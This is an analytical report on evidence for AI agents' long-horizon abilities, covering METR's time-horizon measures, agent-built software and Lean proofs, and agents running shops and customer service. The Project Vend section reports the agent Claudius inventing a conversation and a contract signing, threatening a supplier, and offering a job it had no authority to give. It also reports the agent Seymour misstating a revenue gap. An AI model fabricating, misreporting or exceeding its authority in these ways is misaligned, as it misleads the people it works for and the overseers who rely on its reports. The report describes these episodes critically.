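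Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has a horizon of about four hours at 80% success. Forecasters estimate horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a five-point gain has roughly corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam calculates that the estimate for OpenAI is 33 times the company's internal figure and the estimate for Google is 41 times Google's, which puts the estimates at about nine hours and six hours, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the extrapolated METR trend would predict.

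OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The calculation below applies METR's formula to the two groups of tasks, using the midpoint of each time range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
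| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, but this is partly a coincidence, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and the October result does not. An 80% horizon calculated this way is also uncertain, because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

The table supports Naam's estimate of the level but complicates his point about growth. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, but the 50% horizon more than doubled. It doubled about every five months, close to the 131 days METR measured on its benchmark for models since 2023. So whether the logs show slow or fast progress depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

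A likely explanation is that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher may ask for something impossible, describe the task too vaguely or change their mind, or the agent's tools may break. If one request in five were hopeless, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and even a perfect one would have no meaningful 80% horizon. Leaving those requests out of the October figures would raise the success rates to about 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon to about 44 minutes. If only one in ten were hopeless, leaving them out would give a horizon of about 26 minutes.

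Naam's own adjustment is meant to correct for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and he says the uncertainty in it doesn't much affect his conclusions. The rough calculation supports this, since even 44 minutes is far below nine hours. Whether to adjust depends on the question. Benchmark tasks come with full instructions and a known solution, so a fair comparison with them should leave out hopeless requests. But an employee has to deal with vague requests and broken tools, and an employer would want to know how often an agent fails because of them.

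The human times matter more. METR's testers were skilled but new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. If so, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's testers up to two hours 40 minutes, which is two thirds of the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview and a little under a third of the nine-hour extrapolation. Naam replies that the gaps are much more than tenfold, which is true of the extrapolations. But the four-hour horizon METR measured is only 15 times his 16 minutes, so most of that gap could come from differences in how METR and OpenAI count human time.

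But ten is the top of the range, and nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks. If experts were only three times as fast, the extrapolated horizon would still be 11 times too long. A constant difference in human speed, like a constant error in METR's own timings, would not change the growth rate.

The choice of tasks could bias the comparison either way. Researchers probably avoid delegating work they expect an agent to do badly, which makes the agents look better. They may also do very quick jobs themselves when explaining the job would take as long as doing it, so the short tasks in the log could be unusually awkward. Once agents can do the easy two-hour tasks, researchers may give them harder ones, and success on two-hour tasks would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

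The best reply to Naam is that everyday users write less complete instructions than benchmark designers do. A METR task has to include everything the agent needs, because nobody will answer its questions. A researcher supervising an agent can type half a sentence, see what the agent does and correct it. The task then no longer counts as unaided, even if one more sentence at the start would have made the correction unnecessary. The unaided rate therefore depends partly on how carefully people write requests they expect to supervise. Giving agents a sample of these requests again with complete instructions would show how much of the gap incomplete instructions explain.

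Naam accepts that METR's chart may accurately measure benchmark performance. OpenAI's 46% is better evidence of how long an agent can be left alone with ordinary requests than an extrapolated nine-hour horizon, at least for work like OpenAI's.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Success on individual tasks doesn't show whether a company's research as a whole is moving faster. Faster coding may achieve little if researchers then have to wait for experiments to finish. METR tried to measure the overall effect on research speed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

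METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it used to compare how fast Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

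They had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but thezvi quotes it as saying that it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 given in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* says that three of these finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so for now they have to rely on METR for the evidence that favours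 a lasting acceleration.

METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training did not start growing faster, so that does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that share very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and a company that is behind can adopt methods others have already proved. METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. It also says that its index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

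These objections are more about the cause and size of the speed-up than about whether there was one. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

Anthropic staff told METR's investigators that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's staff gave a similar account of their own models, crediting people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff working on the first and largest stage of training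 said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

Other measures at Anthropic give much larger numbers. In informal polls, staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

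METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Both numbers could be accurate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, all the work together would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45% would take up about 90% of the new total time, so speeding up the first part further would hardly help.

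Anthropic has also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks five months later was 46%, but that counts only unaided successes, and people helped with more than half of OpenAI's successful long tasks. Comparing the two rates means little unless Anthropic also excluded successes where people helped.

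Readers can check only part of METR's case. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

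Despite the redactions, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared the public report with a private version and other internal data.

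## Case reports: large software projects built by agents

The tasks in OpenAI's logs would take a person hours. Companies have also described much larger projects, such as a compiler or an operating system, that could take a human team months. Case reports are often the only evidence of how agents perform on projects that large. But the company that writes a report usually also sells the agent, and it chooses which projects to describe.

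Six questions help readers interpret such a report. Who chose the project, and did they choose it because it suited agents? How many attempts failed first? What did people prepare, and what did they fix along the way? How did people check the result? What did it cost? Does anyone use the software?

### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* answers most of the six questions.

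He chose the project to find the limit of what each new Claude model could do. Earlier models had failed at it. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big, real program.

For the new attempt, each agent had its own copy of the code, and no agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that the others would pick something else. It then did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. The harness immediately started a fresh session, in which the agent had no memory of the last one and relied on progress notes in the project's files. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. That cost doesn't include Carlini's time or the attempts with earlier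 models.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He collected good ones, watched for mistakes the agents were making and added new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. The agents worked from one task to the next without supervision, but an expert kept improving the tests and checks they relied on.

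His help mattered most when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel is a single program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established free compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for a random selection. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled that selection correctly. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the fault was. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

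The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

The compiler still depends on GCC in places. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The agents' own tools for the last steps of building a program were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The code the compiler produces is also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but each repair tended to break something else.

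Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison writes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. That comparison fits the choice of project. Although the agents had no internet access, programmers have been writing and explaining C compilers for decades, and the model had presumably learned from much of that material in training. Carlini published the code as an experiment and says it can't yet replace a real compiler.

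### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's first developer trial, attempted a larger project, building a web browser from scratch. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on the browser at the same time. They produced over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, compared with about two billion for Carlini's agents. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that some agents planned the work and created tasks, and others carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished.

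Willison found that the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the name on the browser's tab was garbled. He was still impressed. He had recently predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now thought he might have been off by three years. He had also predicted that such a project would rely on the large public collections of tests that come with web standards, calling these tests a "cheat code" for building a browser.

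Cursor said it wanted to learn how far agents could get with projects that take human teams months, and a partly working browser helps answer that. According to snowan's notes on the company's post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, new agents could still understand the code and make progress despite the amount of machine-written code, and hundreds of agents could add changes to the same version with few conflicts.

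That is better evidence about how the agents coordinated than about the quality of the browser. The million lines of code may include a lot of repetition, since language models often rewrite functions that a program already has. Carlini had to assign one of his agents to merge duplicate code. The browser may also display a page correctly without being secure. It has to stop malicious sites from reading the user's data, and nobody can tell from a screenshot whether it does.

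The notes list other Cursor projects, including a 1.6-million-line spreadsheet program modelled on Excel. In a project closer to ordinary paid work, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own software from one interface library to another, adding about 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. A company can judge that kind of job by whether its product still works afterwards. The browser's code is public under the name FastRender. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is a later interview with the engineer who ran the experiment.

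### An operating system in eight days

According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that it started and assigned work), which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. Anthropic described the project when it released the model in November 2026.

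The system boots on a laptop. It has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, as well as file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that the system has Claude built in.

Booting on a real machine is a demanding test because many parts have to work together. If the disk driver fails, for example, the system may not load at all. But the test is brief, and it doesn't show whether files survive a power cut, whether an attacker could get past the login screen, or whether the system runs on other laptops. People normally find such faults by using a system for months, and this one was a prototype.

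Eight days also understates the effort. If all 1,000 subagents had worked throughout, their combined running time would be about 22 years. Neither Mediasat nor TechRadar reports what the project cost, how many earlier attempts failed or how often the engineer stepped in. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says more generally that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. The operating system is a good example of that ability, but three of the six questions remain unanswered.

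### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic has documented its work on Fermat's Last Theorem much more fully. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Wiles's proof takes 129 pages and depends on a large body of earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had formalised.

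The first run took 11 days in August 2026 and used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng. Prove2Me maps which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what still needs a proof.

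According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. But the agents built on human work, using Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects on the theorem.

Agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), but another found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove the lemma. The agents often overestimated how long work would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes.

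Lean accepted the result, but Prove2Me had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, so Anthropic rebuilt the entire proof as one project. A tool called comparator then confirmed that the final statement was the real theorem and not a weaker one with the same name. Any odd definitions an agent might have introduced in the intermediate steps are therefore less worrying, because the proof still has to end at the correct statement.

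Anthropic also ran a second checker, nanoda, written separately in another programming language. Nanoda accepted every part of the proof, so the result doesn't depend on Lean's software alone. This matters because the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the same theorem appear as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

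Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate human project to formalise the theorem, also checked the proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled all 13.4 million lines and ran comparator himself, and that the proof passed. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it about the theorem, which they already believed. He says the news is that agents can formalise thousands of pages of published mathematics in days.

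Buzzard still has work to do, because his project is also meant to produce a proof that people can read and explore, along with definitions that others can reuse. The agents' proof is poor at both. Anthropic published an assessment that Claude wrote of its own work, which lists the problems:

- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.
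- One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and most of those needed individual repair.
- The famous theorems along the way, such as Ribet's, are proved only in the special cases that this argument needs.

Claude concluded that Mathlib would not accept the files as they stand. METR's maintainers had rejected many working patches for similar reasons, but here the proof is certainly correct, so it is easy to separate whether the work is correct from whether maintainers would accept it.

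In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. The Russian technology site ixbt.com describes the run in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
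| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A database and Git, organised by the lead agent |
| Starting material | The goal, Mathlib and some human files | 60 statements to prove, an outline, definitions and 47 lemmas from earlier work |

This time, Anthropic did not tell the agents how to organise themselves. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up five database tables for assigning tasks, sharing plans and recording finished work. It first divided the 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes, they had proved three and judged 47 too hard for the time available. The lead agent set the hard ones aside and moved nearly all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The agents then returned to the hard statements, and increasingly created and claimed tasks without waiting for instructions.

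The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's argument relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. Once most of the other statements were done, the lead agent assigned about 750 agents to the theorem, and they split the work into 2,418 smaller tasks. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the model was only one of the differences. The second run used many more agents, and they started with a list of the right intermediate statements. Choosing those statements had been a large part of the first run. However, the second team worked without Prove2Me, which the first had needed to succeed. A separate test gives a better idea of the new model's contribution. thezvi reports that, with the largest team tested, Fable 5.2 scored 35% on formalising the theorem,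 compared with 21% for the best earlier Claude model. Fable 5.2 completed the proof only in the 1,000-agent run.

Buzzard received £1 million to run his project for five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. The six billion output tokens in the first run would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million, and the two billion in the second would cost $80,000 at Fable 5.2's $40. Input tokens would add to both bills, perhaps by a lot, since Carlini's agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

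### Hobbyists and the games they rebuilt

The compiler, the browser, the operating system and the proof all come from companies that sell agents. Hobbyists also use AI for large software projects. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they were using it to recover the source code of commercial video games. Publishers normally sell only the compiled program, so fans who want to repair a game or move it to a new machine have to work out source code that compiles to the same program. This used to take teams of volunteers years.

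TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits agents because software can check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the hobbyist takes one function from the game, writes source code that might have produced it, compiles that code and compares the resulting instructions with the original ones. If they differ, the comparison shows where. An agent can repeat this thousands of times without a person checking its progress, and it can't pass off code that doesn't match as correct.

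Carlini used GCC in much the same way, and in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, agents also have an original program to imitate. In an article on scientific computing, Anthropic recommends long unsupervised runs for similar jobs, such as converting old Fortran programs to a modern language or debugging a large program against a reference version. These jobs have a clear goal and need only occasional check-ins from people.

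The original game also settles most design questions, such as what the game should do and whether players would enjoy it. However, code can match the original exactly and still be hard for a person to change. Compilers usually discard the names programmers give to functions, so matching code can be full of meaningless names.

These projects did harm that no benchmark measures. On 15 October, the people who run decomp.dev, a site for such hobbyists, announced that they were closing it because AI had broken the community side of the work. Volunteers had been getting company and practice from the work, as well as source code.

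### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Agents can also produce useful work faster than people can act on it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is about 22 open reports for every fix.

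The ledger shows only about 4% of the reported flaws as fixed, but the other reports could still be correct. Some may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixed. For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, change the code without breaking anything and release a new version. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to do this. Users are no safer until they finish, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much the agents have improved security.

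The same limit applies to agents that write code. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. A person can't read a million lines in the week it takes agents to write them. Lean could do most of the checking for the proof. The operating system has no equivalent, so somebody would have to review and test it at length before relying on it.

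### Why there is no success rate

By November 2026, teams of agents had written a compiler that builds Linux and an operating system that boots on a laptop, and had formalised one of the most difficult proofs in mathematics. Carlini had not expected even the compiler to be possible so early in 2026.

To calculate a success rate, readers would also need to know how many projects failed. If a company tried 50 large projects and published reports on the five best, those reports would look the same whether five or 45 of the projects had succeeded. Anthropic does report that its first attempts at Fermat failed, but it doesn't say how many there were. It also changed the agents' platform before they succeeded, so even a full count would mix results from different setups.

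The choice of projects also biases these reports, because each project had something to check the agents' work against. The compiler had GCC and thousands of tests, the browser had the web standards, the proof had Lean, and the games had their originals. An employer can infer much less from these successes about a project without such a reference, like a new product for customers who haven't yet decided what they want. A company could measure a success rate by choosing a varied list of projects in advance, fixing the budget and the amount of human help, and publishing every result. The FrontierSWE benchmark does this on a smaller scale, but doing it for projects the size of an operating system would be very expensive.

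## Case reports: agents running businesses, serving customers and doing research

A shop has no equivalent of GCC or Lean to check an agent's work. Its owner has to judge the agent's decisions by customers' reactions and the bank balance, which also depend on location, season and luck. Of the six questions for software projects, the one about human help matters most here, because an agent can't stack shelves or sign a lease.

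### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated Vending-Bench, set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent that staff called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop for about a month with instructions to make a profit.

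Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could search the web, and it could keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers were real and paid with real money.

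The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The steepest loss began when an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube. Other people wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, then bought a large batch and offered them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one employee questioned the discount, Claudius said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

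On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how the agent recovered.

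Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes what happened when the company made those changes. The company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list showing what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering something. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

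The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80%. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"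 until morning. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many weaknesses. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, partly because it had a separate job.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so its results can't show how much each change helped. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped the shop even with the old model.

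People who kept trying could still fool Claudius. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Seymour.

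Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, for physical work and to resolve problems with customers. The fall in losses therefore shows that people and agents together ran the shop better, but not that the agents could have run it alone.

### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, more freedom to run Andon Market, a gift shop the company opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a debit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, found painters, chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants.

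Petersson, one of the founders, said Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases. The company also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months, the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for those months was $30,000, so the shop would have lost at least $32,000 even without rent.

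The founders probably reduced sales by leaving out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a phone and ask Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that they wanted to learn what the agent could handle more than they wanted retail profits. No person has run the same shop on the same budget, so the loss can't be compared with a human manager's results.

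Other failures are easier to blame on the agent. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. It mixed up the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee told the New York Times that she often had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

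John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs in person in June, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. The Next Web reports that they spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker, possibly the first dismissal by an AI. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and Andon Labs' staff had to tell it to look the policy up. Even then, it first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge" (Pirate Wires, 2026). People reviewed the decision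 and carried it out.

Accounts of the months before the dismissal also conflict. The Next Web says Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. But Entrepreneur, citing the New York Times, says employees were late 27 times in total and Luna's only response was some version of "no worries". Either way, the dismissal is poor evidence that an agent can manage staff without supervision.

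Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, had similar trouble. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that they would probably explode, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona repeatedly ordered too much because earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could read, according to the company's explanation in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

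About a month after opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. By August, the Israeli news site Ynet put its spending under Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $38,000 and its revenue at $9,000. If these figures are right, the café had spent about $8,000 more than its budget and revenue combined. Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which began ordering less. Comparing the two models would unfairly favour GPT-5.5, because Gemini's period included setup costs.

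### A business that stopped at a demonstration

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a broader task before its public release in November 2026. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he writes that he asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. It also compiled records of equipment that cities already owned, including its age and price, and produced a marketing plan and a list of proposed prices. Fable had begun scheduling recurring tasks and had asked for permission to send public-records requests when Mollick told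 it to make only a demonstration.

Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped because he worried the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. Some of the infrastructure the business needed didn't exist yet, and Fable's plan assumed it would be easy to build. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%.

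The trial produced a plausible plan and sample issues, but no paying customers. It therefore doesn't show whether sales representatives would buy the service or renew it, or whether Fable could keep the information accurate for a year. Mollick thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be about 13 hours a month, or 39 times the limit he had set.

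### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents a shared goal, a group chat and their own computers, and lets the public watch. The first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Over 30 days, four agents set up a donation page, promoted it on social media and raised about $2,000, mostly for Helen Keller International.

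Visitors could type in the group chat that month. Some gave the agents useful advice and others distracted them, so the total doesn't show what the agents would have raised alone. Some donors may also have given because they were curious about a fundraiser run by AI, and later ones might raise much less as the novelty fades.

For a later goal, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to the event, in a San Francisco park, and the agents needed a human volunteer there to help run it. Still, they got strangers to a real place at a set time, which is more than most benchmarks require. The models behind both results are now well over a year old.

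### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has used an AI assistant for customer service on a far larger scale. In *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month* (2024), the company reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and done as much work as 700 full-time staff. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna also reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

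All of these figures came from Klarna, and some are hard to interpret. If each of the 2.3 million chats took 11 minutes, 700 people would each have to work about 600 hours in a month, nearly four times a full-time job. The figures are consistent if staff usually handled about four chats at once, or if the assistant's chats were easier than average. If its chats were easier, that explains part of the drop from 11 minutes to two. A fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence that the answers worked, but it could also happen because customers gave up.

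The software engineer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and reported in *Klarna's AI chatbot* that it mostly repeated the company's help pages and passed harder questions to a person. This suggests that much of the assistant's work was routine, although one user's test can't establish how it handled millions of chats.

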